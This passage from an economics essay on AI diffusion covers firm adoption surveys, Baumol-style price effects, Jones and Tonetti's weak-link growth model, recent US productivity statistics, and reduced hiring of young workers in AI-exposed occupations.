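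The American figures are similar. Between November 2025 and January 2026, 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper. These firms employed 32% of workers, because large firms are more likely to use AI. Of the firms using AI, 57% used it in three or fewer functions.

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 19.8% of firms, and 37% of those with at least 250 employees, were using AI by 3 May 2026. Since December, use had grown among firms with 20 or more employees but had not changed significantly among smaller ones, so the gap between large and small firms was still widening. Comparisons with data from before November 2025 are unreliable because the bureau changed its question that month. It used to ask about AI use "in producing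 goods or services" and now asks about use in any business function, including office work.

### How heavily they use it

OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* provides evidence of a widening gap. It compares the 10% of OpenAI's business customers that use AI the most with typical customers. In January 2026 the top group generated 2.6 times as many output tokens per active user, and by June the ratio had risen to 8.3. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, so output tokens measure how much the AI writes.

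These figures have limits. OpenAI benefits if companies worry that they are using too little of its product. It also re-ranks customers each month, so the top group in June may not contain the same firms as in January. Tokens measure the amount of text, which depends heavily on the task. An agent that rewrites a program may generate far more text than an employee who asks a few questions. By June, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, produced 64% of its business customers' output tokens. Part of the jump from 2.6 to 8.3 therefore probably reflects some firms' switch from chatting to agents.

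OpenAI describes tokens as a proxy for depth of use in *From assistance to execution* (2026). Its chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, said in *The gap is widening between corporate AI adopters and laggards* (Capelouto, 2026) that heavy token use does not necessarily mean higher productivity and that measuring the return on AI spending is "frankly difficult to do." He expects AI to follow the same pattern as the internet, where he noted that early users pulled ahead and others caught up once the gains were proven.

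*Buried in OpenAI's latest research* (Fortune, 2026) highlights a less flattering result from the company's research. With other factors held constant, customers that used more tokens or sent more messages did not have significantly higher revenue per employee. The revenue figures date from before the employees began to use ChatGPT, so they cannot show whether AI raised revenue, but they do suggest that the heaviest users were not simply the firms that already earned the most per worker.

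European data also cast doubt on the idea that heavy AI use is concentrated among established leaders. Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues analysed surveys by the European Central Bank (ECB) and the European Commission in *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area*. In late 2025, only 7% of the firms surveyed made significant use of AI. Another 31% described their use as moderate, 33% hardly ever used it and 27% had no use for it at all, as The Brussels Times reported in *Euro area firms face rising borrowing costs* (2026). Among firms with at least 250 employees, 87% made some use of AI, compared with 60% of those with fewer than ten. But only 7% to 8% of firms in every size group used it significantly. Among firms that used AI, roughly one in eight of the smallest was a heavy user, compared with one in twelve of the largest.

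Firms judged their own use, so a ten-person design studio may call its use "significant" with a few subscriptions, while a bank would need to change hundreds of processes to say the same. Still, firms founded around or after late 2022, when advanced chatbots arrived, were also more likely to use AI heavily. Some of the firms that pull ahead may therefore be small ones that organised their work around AI from the start, rather than today's largest companies.

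Heavy use of AI requires money. Chaloupka, Lalinský and Lopez-Garcia (2026) report in *What separates firms that use AI intensively from firms that don't?* that more than 84% of intensive users had invested in AI, compared with 33% of moderate users. Intensive users planned to devote about a fifth of their total investment to AI in 2026 and were more likely to combine several sources of finance. Almost any firm can start with a cheap subscription, but firms that want to build AI into their main work face the same obstacles that slowed earlier digital catch-up.

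### What firms have gained so far

Three research teams surveyed businesses around the end of 2025. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) worked with central banks to ask executives in four countries the same questions. For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) questioned 603 American finance chiefs through an established quarterly survey and 145 through other business networks. Ferrando and colleagues used the ECB survey to compare firms that use AI with firms that do not.

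| | Yotzov and colleagues | Baslandze and colleagues | Ferrando and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answered | Nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | 748 senior finance executives in the US | About 5,000 firms in the euro area |
| Firms using AI | 69% | More than half had invested in it | About 70% |
| Productivity effect so far | 89% reported none over three years | Average gain of 1.8% in 2025, by executives' own estimates | No significant difference between users and non-users |
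| Expected effect | Average gain of 1.4% over the next three years | Average gain of 3.0% in 2026 | Higher only for heavy users in information technology and research |

The first two surveys can both be right, because an average can be positive even if most firms gain nothing. If one firm in ten gained 18% and the others gained nothing, the average would be 1.8%. The executives' estimates may also be too generous. Baslandze and colleagues asked separately how much AI had changed revenue and staff numbers, then calculated the productivity gain from the answers. If AI raised a firm's revenue by 1% and left its workforce unchanged, the implied gain is 1%. *AI, productivity, and work*, their later summary, reports that the average gain calculated this way was only about 0.6% in 2025, with 1.8% expected for 2026.

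They attribute the difference to delay and to quality improvements that customers have not yet paid for. Executives could also be overestimating a technology they have just bought. Both explanations fit the 2025 figures, but if delay is responsible, revenue should catch up with the executives' estimates over the next few years.

The expected gains from AI are small compared with the earlier divergence between firms. A gain of 1.4% over three years is less than half a percentage point a year, whereas before AI the frontier firms were gaining more than two points a year on other manufacturers and more than three on other service firms. But the distribution of the gains matters more than the average. If a tenth of firms captured all of the expected gain, they would gain 14% over three years, or more than 4% a year, which would more than double the pace at which leaders were pulling away.

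The surveys give only a rough idea of how the gains are distributed. Yotzov and colleagues find that executives at larger and better-paying firms expect bigger gains, and that US executives expect 2.25% over three years. Baslandze and colleagues put the implied gain in 2025 at about 0.8% in finance and other high-skill services and 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services. The leading industries were gaining twice as fast, but the difference was only 0.4 percentage points.

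Ferrando and colleagues counted a firm's productivity as rising if its turnover had grown faster than its workforce, rather than relying on executives to judge what AI had done. This rough measure tracked official productivity figures well between 2014 and 2022. On average, firms that used AI did as well as those that didn't. In information technology and research, however, AI users were more likely to report rising productivity, and those running only small pilots did about as well as those using AI heavily.

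Ferrando and colleagues suggest that the first step of adoption may matter most. It is at least as plausible that well-run firms that were already improving were quicker to try something new. It would be surprising if a pilot project raised productivity as much as a thorough reorganisation.

All three teams finished their surveys before the shift to agents that OpenAI recorded in the first half of 2026. If agents are much more useful than chatbots, these figures understate what the heaviest users have gained since.

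### Do weaker firms gain as much as weaker workers?

The strongest reason to expect AI to narrow the gap comes from experiments on individual workers. *Who Uses AI (and How)?* (Imas, 2026) reviews several of them. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents who received an AI assistant that suggested replies during conversations. The average gain was 15%, but less experienced agents gained 30% to 35%, while the best fifth gained almost no speed and the quality of their work fell slightly. Studies of writers and programmers have also found that the less experienced tend to gain most.

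If AI helps novices most, its effect on the gap between firms might depend on which firms adopt it. Suppose experienced call-centre agents resolve three cases an hour and novices resolve two. A centre where 80 of 100 agents are experienced averages 2.8 cases per agent, 27% more than the 2.2 at a centre where only 20 are. If AI makes novices 30% faster and does nothing for experienced agents, the stronger centre's lead shrinks to 9% when both centres adopt it and grows to 33% when only the stronger one does.

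The same tool can therefore narrow or widen the gap, depending on which firms adopt it, and larger firms have so far been much more likely to do so. The example also assumes that the weaker centre lags because its staff are less skilled. If it lags because it has few customers, outdated systems or poor managers, giving novices better information will help much less.

In an experiment with 640 small-business owners in Kenya, Otis and colleagues gave a random selection of them access to an AI mentor through WhatsApp. On average, their businesses did no better. But revenue rose by more than 15% at businesses that had been doing well and fell by about 8% at those that had been doing badly. The AI gave both groups similar advice. The struggling owners asked about harder, more open-ended problems, where the advice was less practical. In the call centre, by contrast, the customer chose the problem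 and the assistant was built into the agent's work. Many decisions in running a firm are more like those of the Kenyan owners, which weakens the case that AI will automatically help weak firms.

Larger firms also vary in how much they gain from AI. Chen and Stratton followed about 100,000 engineers at 500 firms that bought AI coding tools at different times, and compared firms that already had the tools with firms that had not yet bought them. Engineers did 8.5% more coding and finished tasks 8.7% faster, but this did not raise output overall. Output rose at firms that sell software but not at firms that use it for something else, such as a retailer with a website. A software company can turn extra code into a product, while a retailer may have no use for it. Eighteen months after the purchase, only about half the engineers had started using the tools.

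### Why adopters look better than AI made them

Many reports find that firms that use AI perform better than firms that do not. The Census Bureau working paper, for example, found that American firms that use AI more broadly have better commercial results. Such comparisons exaggerate the effect of AI if firms that were already strong are more likely to adopt it, a problem economists call selection.

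Suppose half of 100 firms are well managed and produce 120 units per worker, while the other half produce 100. Thirty of the well-managed firms adopt AI, but only ten of the others do, and AI has no effect on productivity. The 40 adopters average 115 units per worker and the 60 non-adopters about 107. The adopters appear almost 8% more productive only because a larger share of them are well managed.

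There is good evidence that firms already ahead are more likely to use AI. Yotzov and colleagues found higher use at more productive firms. Calvino, Costa and Haerle (2026), in *Digital technology diffusion in the age of AI*, studied firms in 15 OECD countries and traced part of the adopters' advantage to differences in education, IT skills and earlier digital investment, especially for AI. Imas cites a similar finding for individuals, that Danish workers who took up ChatGPT were already earning more before it existed.

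Selection can also work in the opposite direction. The economist Peter Claeys studied about 60,000 Spanish firms between 2017 and 2019 and found that the most productive firms invested in online sales, but laggards also invested more in new technologies to catch up. If struggling firms turn to AI for the same reason, simply comparing users with non-users would make it look less useful than it is. OpenAI's heavy users had not been earning more per employee beforehand, and they may include some firms like these.

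If most firms that adopt AI were already ahead, a study that ignores this selection would overestimate AI's effect, but it would still be right that leaders were pulling away. Even if AI raised productivity by the same 5% at every adopter, the gap would widen because most of the adopters were already ahead. The gap narrows only if weaker firms adopt at a similar rate or gain considerably more when they do.

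Some of the hesitation to invest in AI may be easy to overcome. Baslandze and colleagues found that fewer than half of small firms had invested in AI by 2025, but many planned to start in 2026. In the euro area, about 80% of firms underestimated the share of their competitors that had invested, and the average underestimate across all firms was 18 percentage points. Researchers told a randomly chosen group of firms the true figure, and those firms then raised their own planned rate of AI investment by nearly two points. This suggests that some firms are slow partly because they do not know how many of their rivals have invested.

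## How prices and demand spread or contain the gains

If AI makes accountants ten times as productive and does nothing for barbers, barbers may still be better off. Accounting becomes cheaper, and barbershops have to pay enough to keep their staff from leaving for better jobs. How much of the gain reaches barbers depends on whether workers can move between sectors and how buyers respond when a sector's prices fall.

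### Why haircuts cost more when factories improve

The American economist William Baumol described this mechanism in 1967 in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*. He divided the economy into activities where output per hour keeps rising and activities where it can hardly rise. Live music belongs to the second group. A half-hour quintet takes five musicians a total of two and a half hours of labour, and audiences would object if they played it faster.

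Suppose an hour's work produces either one chair or one haircut, and that chairmakers and barbers both earn $20 an hour. If labour is the only cost, a chair and a haircut each sell for $20. A better method then doubles the number of chairs a worker makes in an hour. Factories compete for workers until pay reaches $40, and a chair still costs $20. Barbers could now earn $40 by changing jobs, so barbershops must match that pay, and the price of a haircut rises to $40. A barber still gives one haircut an hour, but an hour's pay now buys two chairs instead of one. Economists call this rise in the relative cost of activities with slow productivity growth the Baumol effect.

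The effect works against a dual economy in pay even while productivity diverges. Valued at the old prices, the chairmaker now produces $40 an hour and the barber $20. At current prices, each produces and earns $40 an hour. Statistics on productivity growth usually hold prices constant, so they can show a widening gap between two sectors even when their workers earn the same.

The Baumol effect could also explain the rise in American university fees, which Temin blamed largely on politics. Lecturers lead seminars no faster than they did in 1980, but universities have to pay them enough to keep them from leaving for other professions.

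Baumol concluded that if people consume chairs and haircuts in fixed proportions, ever more workers have to cut hair, and growth in the whole economy slows towards the rate at which barbershops become more productive.

The Baumol effect spreads the gains only if barbers can take factory jobs. Few barbers need to leave, but their employers have to believe that they could. Many workers in Temin's low-wage sector lack the education that better jobs require, so their employers do not have to match frontier pay. Haircuts and childcare stay cheap, and professionals benefit from both cheap software and cheap services. Lewis's Barbados, with its many domestic servants, was an economy of this kind. Cheap personal services in a rich country can therefore be a sign that the Baumol effect is failing.

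### What a tenfold gain in one sector adds to the whole

A simple formula shows how much the rest of the economy limits a gain in one part of it. Suppose the frontier sector receives a share s of all spending and its output then rises A-fold, while the inputs and output of every other sector stay the same. Total output is multiplied by

[1 − s + s × A^((e − 1)/e)]^(e/(e − 1))

where e is the elasticity of substitution between the frontier sector's products and everything else. With s at 20%, A at 10 and e at 0.5, the term A^((e − 1)/e) is 10 to the power −1, or 0.1. The bracket is 0.8 + 0.02 = 0.82, and the outer power is −1, so total output rises to 1 ÷ 0.82, or by 22%. When e is exactly one, the formula reduces to A to the power s.

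| Elasticity (e) | Rise in total output | Fall in the relative price of frontier products | Frontier sector's share of spending afterwards | Rise in total output if frontier output became unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 22% | 99% | 2.4% | 25% |
| 1 | 58% | 90% | 20% | No limit |
| 2 | 105% | 68% | 44% | No limit |

With an elasticity of 0.5, buyers have little use for ten times as much of the frontier sector's output, so its price relative to everything else falls to a hundredth of its previous level. Ten times the quantity at a hundredth of the price brings in a tenth of the revenue, so the sector almost disappears from people's budgets. Increasing its output without limit, rather than tenfold, would add only another three percentage points to total output.

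With an elasticity of 2, buyers readily switch to the cheaper products. Total output doubles, but the frontier sector's share of spending rises from 20% to 44%. If few people work in that sector or own it, most people could see little of the growth. A higher elasticity therefore makes the gains larger but concentrates spending on the sector that produced them, whereas a low elasticity spreads smaller gains through falling prices.

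The formula assumes that workers stay in their sectors, and the result changes if they can move. Suppose labour is the only input, 20 of 100 workers are in the frontier sector and everyone earns the same wage. If frontier workers become ten times as productive and the elasticity is 0.5, frontier employment falls from 20 to about seven. The other 13 move to the lagging sector, where their output is worth more than the extra frontier products they would otherwise have made. Everyone's real pay rises by 34%. With an elasticity of 2, frontier employment grows to 71 and real pay nearly triples, much as Lewis would have expected.

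In the earlier invented economy, where AI replaced frontier workers and total pay fell, prices were fixed and the owners of the machines kept the extra output. In this one, prices adjust and workers receive all the income, so everyone is better off even if the frontier sector sheds two thirds of its staff. A fall in frontier jobs harms workers if lagging employers do not have to raise pay, or if frontier firms do not cut their prices.

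### Weak links in American growth

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to apply this reasoning to AI. It divides production into tasks, all of them necessary, and the weak links are the tasks that are hard to improve. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of the iPhone, which has to go through design, manufacturing, marketing and retail. A failure at any of these stages can destroy much of its value.

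In the model, either a person or a machine can do each task, and a firm uses whichever is cheaper. Automation is the switch from a person to a machine. Productivity can rise because machines get better at their tasks, people get better at theirs, or the whole process improves. New inventions count as new ways of doing old tasks. Farmers have always tilled the soil, for instance, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor.

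Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity between tasks at 0.3. They base this on estimates of how easily firms substitute capital for labour, which cluster between 0.3 and 0.7 and which they treat as an upper limit. They also cite computers. A chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but information technology's share of private business income has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. Prices fell faster than use grew, as in the first row of the table. The share had risen from about 3.7% during the boom of the late 1990s, so heavy spending on AI today does not rule out a similar decline later.

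In the growth accounting, a firm automates a task when the machine and the worker cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving while the worker barely does. Jones and Tonetti think a graduate today would probably be only a little better than one in 1950 at writing an essay or inverting a matrix without a computer.

To measure this, they needed to know how many tasks machines had taken over. They had OpenAI's Deep Research, an AI research tool, list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how much of each one machines did in each decade. By this measure, the automated share of tasks in American private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. Each year, machines took over an average of 1.7% of the tasks people still did.

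As machines take over tasks, workers concentrate on the remaining ones, so each of those gets more labour. With an elasticity of 0.3, this effect adds 1.7 ÷ (1 − 0.3), or about 2.4 percentage points a year, to the productivity of labour as the model defines it. That productivity actually grew by 2.3% a year, so people getting better at their tasks and all other improvements combined contributed about −0.1% a year. Since total factor productivity grew by 1.2% a year and capital received about 35% of income, machines must have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did.

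Jones and Tonetti then imagine that firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 while machines kept improving at the old ones. Total factor productivity growth up to 2023 would have been 87% lower, and 28% lower in agriculture. If new automation had stopped in 1987 instead, growth would have been 20% lower in computers, 50% lower in retail and software, and 57% lower in motor vehicles. Better machines on a fixed set of tasks soon add little because the weak links limit output, so most growth came from extending machines to more tasks.

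These results depend heavily on the AI tool's estimates. If machines took over tasks at half the estimated rate, their lead over people would shrink from 3.6 points to 0.1 in private business and could vanish in software. The figures are also provisional. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), which summarizes a February talk by the two economists, puts automation's contribution to past growth at around half.

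### What unlimited software would be worth

Jones and Tonetti use the same formula to estimate the gain if AI made software free and unlimited. They put software at about 2% of US output. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, output would rise by only about 2%, roughly software's share. The gain would be about 0.9% at their preferred elasticity of 0.3, and 6% at 0.75. The gains are limited because people would still have to do other work, such as driving lorries and treating patients.

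There are two reasons to think 2% is too low. First, it relies on an industry figure that covers software publishers, while many programmers work for banks, shops and hospitals. Second, it assumes the rest of the economy stays the same. If the people and equipment now devoted to software moved to other work and were equally productive there, output in the rest of the economy would rise by about another 2%, but the total gain would still be only about 4%.

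The elasticity matters much more when AI takes over more of the economy. Jones and Tonetti also consider unlimited output from every task that a person could do remotely at a computer, and they value these tasks at a third of GDP. With an elasticity of 0.3, GDP rises by less than a fifth. At 0.5 it rises by half, and at 0.75 it more than triples. The historical evidence supports a low elasticity, but it comes from machines that could do only some tasks, so it is a less reliable guide to a technology that can do many different ones.

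### Two simulated futures

In Jones and Tonetti's longer-run model, automation speeds up research as well as production. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output funds more research.

One simulation assumes that AI continues the historical pattern, with machines improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth rises only from 2% to 2.5% a year by 2075, and in 2060 people are 13% richer than they would have been with constant growth. The other assumes that every industry's machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth then passes 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. It reaches 13% by 2040 in updated figures that Jones presented in May 2026. Without tasks that only people can do, income in the model would become infinite before 2060, meaning the model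 would no longer usefully describe the economy.

| | AI continues the historical pattern | Every industry improves like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Lead of machines over people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Later growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Nearly 10% a year by 2040 |
| If 3% of tasks always need people | Growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year | Growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year |

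Whether growth keeps accelerating depends on how much each round of ideas adds to the resources for finding the next. Jones and Tonetti summarise this in a single number, and growth explodes if it exceeds one. The number is 0.95 in the historical simulation and 2.06 in the computer simulation, so the historical economy is close to the threshold. By their approximation, it would cross the threshold if machines took over about 1.8% of the remaining human tasks each year instead of 1.7%. But crossing it would change little for decades. In the historical simulation, the paths with and without permanently human tasks are indistinguishable for the next 75 years.

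If some essential tasks always need people, the share of income going to capital eventually falls to zero. Machines become so productive that what they make is almost free, and nearly all spending goes to the work they cannot do. This is the Baumol effect taken to its limit, the opposite of the usual fear about AI. Jones sees a mild version in radiology. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans. There are now more radiologists, and they are paid more, because they do much more than read scans.

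The model cannot predict whether AI will produce a dual economy, though, because it has only one wage. In the model, anyone can do any task left to people, and all workers earn the same. In practice, if the remaining human tasks are nursing and electrical work, a displaced accountant would need years of training to share in the high pay. The scarcity that makes weak links valuable would then enrich people who already have the right skills, while competition for unskilled jobs would lower pay in those jobs.

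### Could automation reach the weak links quickly?

Critics of Jones and Tonetti mostly accept their framework but expect machines to take over the remaining tasks much sooner. The blogger Bayesian Investor expects general-purpose robots to match typical human workers around the end of this decade and growth to reach at least 30% a year by 2040. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that will resist automation for decades include calming a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten classroom. Bayesian Investor expects machines to outperform people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth depends on. The remaining weak links would be things like energy supply rather than a shortage of human labour.

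Bayesian Investor rightly notes that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, mostly before AI systems could learn many different tasks, so the historical pace of automation may be a poor guide to the future. But the case for 2030 assumes that skill with text and code will carry over to physical work. Bayesian Investor thinks robots now mainly need ordinary hardware engineering and more training. Jones is more cautious because self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after a 2005 race for driverless vehicles. The two disagree much more about robots than about economics, since the same model would produce much faster growth if automation were faster.

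Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, finds more fault with the model itself. In the model, new ideas improve machines at every task in the same proportion, but companies would have a strong incentive to aim research at the bottlenecks, where a small improvement is worth most. The model also treats ideas about AI like any other ideas, so it cannot represent AI that improves itself. Finally, it has no digital workers whose numbers could grow with investment. Correcting each of these flaws would probably speed up growth in the model, though Coey concedes that suggesting the changes is much easier than building a model that includes them.

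In other economists' models, bottlenecks can be overcome. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes work by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite weak links if automation advances fast enough. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) reach a related result in *Data-Driven Automation*. In their model, every task produces data as people or machines do it, and those data make machines better at that task. When tasks are gross complements, the economy has to keep doing the ones that machines do badly, which produces the data needed to automate them. The demand for slow work that causes the Baumol effect therefore also helps machines take over that work.

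Automation therefore outpaces the Baumol effect in the long run if the returns to data diminish fast enough. The elasticity of substitution between tasks must be no greater than one divided by a measure of the returns to data, a condition that gross complements meet. If tasks substitute for each other easily, investment can instead keep flowing to the tasks that already have the most data, and people keep the rest.

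Even so, the human share declines more and more slowly once most tasks are automated. If it halved each time the elapsed time doubled, for example, and fell from 20% to 10% in ten years, it would take another 20 years to reach 5% and 40 more to reach 2.5%. Wages rise at first and then level off, because the loss of more human tasks offsets each gain from cheaper machine output.

Farboodi and colleagues also describe a phase much like a dual economy. A core of industries that learn from each other's data automates rapidly, and most of the data it generates goes back to the core. The rest of the economy learns little from this data and still relies on people. If any data at all passes from the core to the rest, the divide eventually closes, but how long that takes depends on how much data passes. Closing the divide also does little for workers, whose pay stagnates once machines have taken over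 most tasks. The model assumes full employment and, like Jones and Tonetti's, a single wage.

### Two forecasts from one formula

Economists' forecasts for the next decade differ mainly because economists make different assumptions about what AI can do. Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI will change by the average cost saving on those tasks. Acemoglu estimated that AI could affect about 20% of tasks and would be profitable to use in 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks. Experiments suggested that AI would cut the labour needed for these tasks by 27%, which would lower their total cost by about 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a gain in total factor productivity of about 0.7% over ten years.

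Acemoglu's estimate of a 0.7% productivity gain over a decade amounts to less than 0.1 percentage points a year, as Jones and Tonetti note. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel question some of his inputs and arrive at 0.7 points a year, which would make the economy about 7% more productive after a decade. A gain that large doesn't require extreme assumptions, since it would follow if AI changed a fifth of all tasks and cut their costs by 35%.

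Acemoglu's inputs now look low. The 23% came from a study of computer vision, and the savings came from experiments with early chatbots. AI can now do longer and more varied tasks, and cheaper models have made more of them profitable to automate. But the formula behind both forecasts, though accurate for small changes, overstates the benefit of very large ones if tasks are gross complements, because AI's tasks become a smaller share of total costs as they get cheaper.

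### What the American figures show

Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist who worked on the call-centre experiment, argued in the *Financial Times* in February 2026 that the gains had begun to appear. He estimated that American output per hour grew about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice its average over the previous decade. He argues that firms spend years reorganising and training before a new technology pays off, so measured productivity is weak at first and then rises. Imas (2026), in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, at first found no trace of AI in the national figures but changed that view in March, after a large upward revision to them.

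Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, cites a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco figure of 0.2% growth over a year. Frey argues that people have to check what AI produces, and that this "verification tax" uses up much of the time saved. In Jones and Tonetti's terms, checking is a weak link. In 2026, lawyers at Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading New York firm, filed a court motion with invented citations, and opposing counsel caught the errors. The checking burden is lighter in standardised work such as customer support, where mistakes are easy to spot.

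The two figures measure different things. Brynjolfsson's is output per hour, which rises when workers get more equipment. The San Francisco figure, which Frey describes as labour productivity, is total factor productivity adjusted for how hard firms work their staff and machines. If a factory adds a night shift, its machines produce more without any new technology, and the adjustment removes that gain. The adjustment is an estimate, because nobody can observe effort directly.

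The San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) covers the period up to the second quarter of 2026. The figures are annual rates.

| | 2025 Q3 | 2025 Q4 | 2026 Q1 | 2026 Q2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | 4.55% | 2.33% | 0.08% | 1.20% |
| Total factor productivity | 3.52% | 1.02% | 0.18% | −0.34% |
| Change in how hard firms ran staff and machines | 1.16% | 0.72% | 2.32% | 1.85% |
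| Adjusted total factor productivity | 2.35% | 0.30% | −2.13% | −2.19% |

Over the four quarters, total factor productivity rose by 1.1%, but the adjusted measure, which Frey prefers, fell by 0.4%. On that measure, the case for an AI boom has weakened since he wrote. Technology rarely gets worse, though, so two quarters of decline at more than 2% a year probably reflect errors in measuring effort as well as slow progress.

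Output per hour has held up better. *U.S. Productivity Growth Revival Appears* (Fleming, 2026) reports growth of 2.5% over the year to the end of 2025 and 2.9% over the year to the first quarter of 2026. *AI, Productivity, and Rates* (Klein, 2026) puts growth over the year to the second quarter at about 2%, only slightly above the pre-pandemic trend. The Bureau of Labor Statistics recorded 2.4% for the year to the third quarter. The bureau's average growth rate since the end of 2019 is well above the 1.5% a year of the previous business cycle but hardly above the 2.2% a year since 1947.

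Li (2026), in *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*, calculates that output per hour has grown by 2.5% a year since early 2023, and that 1.3 points of this came from more equipment and more intensive use of it. Total factor productivity grew by 0.7% a year, compared with 0.5% between 2005 and 2022 and 2% during the computer boom of 1996 to 2004. Data centres are an obvious source of the extra equipment, and building them raises output per hour whether or not the AI inside them makes anyone else more productive.

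The early years of the computer boom also looked ambiguous. Output per hour began to pull away from total factor productivity in mid-1996, and gains in total factor productivity became clear only later. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model to estimate the chance that the economy has entered a period of fast growth. At the end of 2025, the chance was 57% based on output per hour and 21% based on adjusted total factor productivity. The model's results were also inconclusive for data ending in 1997, in the middle of what turned out to be a boom. This supports patience more than optimism, since a temporary rise would have produced the same mixed signals.

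Industry figures bear more directly on whether the economy is dividing. The Kansas City Fed found that output per hour grew faster between late 2023 and mid-2025 in industries that use more AI, but that this relationship explained only a small share of the national pickup. Li found that professional services contributed much more to national growth than before the pandemic, while the other three industries that use AI most (information, finance and education) did not. A large gain in a few industries can look small in the national total if prices there fall and their share of spending shrinks, so weak national growth does not prove that the frontier sector is stagnant.

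Real pay is the clearest test of whether AI's gains are spreading as Baumol described, through cheaper goods and competition for workers. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, hourly pay rose by only 0.7% after inflation, less than a third as fast as output per hour. Part of the gap arose because energy pushed up consumer prices faster than the prices of what workers produce. One year is too short to judge whether the gains are spreading.

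## Where workers go when AI-using sectors need fewer of them

Few people have lost their jobs to AI so far. Its clearest effect has been on young people who would normally have been hired for their first job. American and French employers have cut the hiring of beginners most sharply in occupations where AI can do much of the work, while departures have fallen. Fewer frontier jobs would produce a dual economy only if the people frontier firms turn away end up in less productive, worse-paid work and stay there. Researchers know much less about whether that happens.

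### Three effects of automation

Most of this research starts from the work of Acemoglu and the economist Pascual Restrepo, who distinguish three effects of automation on the demand for workers. Displacement occurs when a machine takes over a task people used to do. The productivity effect raises demand for workers in the remaining tasks, because cheaper production lets customers buy more. Technology also creates new tasks in which people have an advantage, as the internet did with web design.

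Total pay is the labour share multiplied by output. Suppose workers receive 60% of output, and AI takes over a tenth of what they do, which cuts their share to 54%. Total pay then falls unless output rises by about 11%. If AI is only slightly cheaper than the people it replaces and output rises by 4%, total pay falls by about 6%. If output rises by 15%, total pay rises by 3.5%. If new tasks raised the labour share to 57%, the rise in output needed to keep total pay from falling would be only about 5%.

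Workers fare worst when a technology replaces them but barely raises productivity, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call a "so-so" technology. An automated phone menu, for example, may save a company the cost of a receptionist without making the company much more productive. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), they estimated that displacement reduced demand for American labour by about 0.5% a year between 1947 and 1987, while new tasks raised it by about as much. Between 1987 and 2017, displacement reduced demand by 0.7% a year, and new tasks offset only half of the loss.

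Nobody can yet do the same calculation for AI. The French Treasury's economics department, DG Trésor, concluded in 2026 that studies cannot determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time has passed and most firms still make only modest use of AI. Even if AI adds jobs overall, the industries that use it most may lose jobs if buyers want only a little more of what they sell.

### Why hiring falls first

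A firm that needs fewer people rarely has to dismiss anyone, because some staff leave every year. Suppose an insurer has 100 employees, loses 20 a year and normally hires 20 replacements, 12 of them beginners. If AI lets it manage with 95 people, it can hire 15 instead. If the five unfilled jobs would all have gone to beginners, the insurer's workforce shrinks by 5% but its hiring of beginners falls by 42%. Layoff statistics would not show this loss of openings for people seeking a first job.

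Firms may have good reason to employ fewer beginners in particular. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, suggest that AI is best at codified knowledge, which people learn from textbooks and written procedures. New graduates have plenty of it, but experienced staff also have tacit knowledge gained through practice, such as how to calm an angry client. They find that employment of young workers has grown more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, while employment of older workers has grown faster in those that rely on tacit knowledge. The result for young workers is only suggestive, because it disappears once the researchers account for the share of workers in each occupation who have degrees.

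### What American payrolls show

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records from ADP, a payroll company, to follow the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026. Their sample had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers each month. They sorted occupations into five groups using an existing estimate of how much of the work language models could do.

Of every 100 workers aged 22 to 25 at these firms in November 2022, when ChatGPT launched, about 57 were in the two most exposed groups. By June 2026 that number had fallen to about 51, while the number in the other three groups had grown from 43 to 47. If the two most exposed groups had grown at the same rate as the others, they would have had about 63 workers. The study's main result is the 19% shortfall from 63 to 51.

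By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025. The 16% that the Federal Reserve economists cited came from an earlier version of the study, which used a statistical model to remove shocks that affected whole firms. The researchers now prefer the simpler comparison because it requires no modelling choices.

They found no comparable gap among experienced workers. Employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 4% across all ages, compared with 6% across the whole sample, so AI has not caused widespread job losses at these firms. Departures fell in both exposed and less exposed occupations, and young workers' departures fell at least as much in the exposed ones. The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs.

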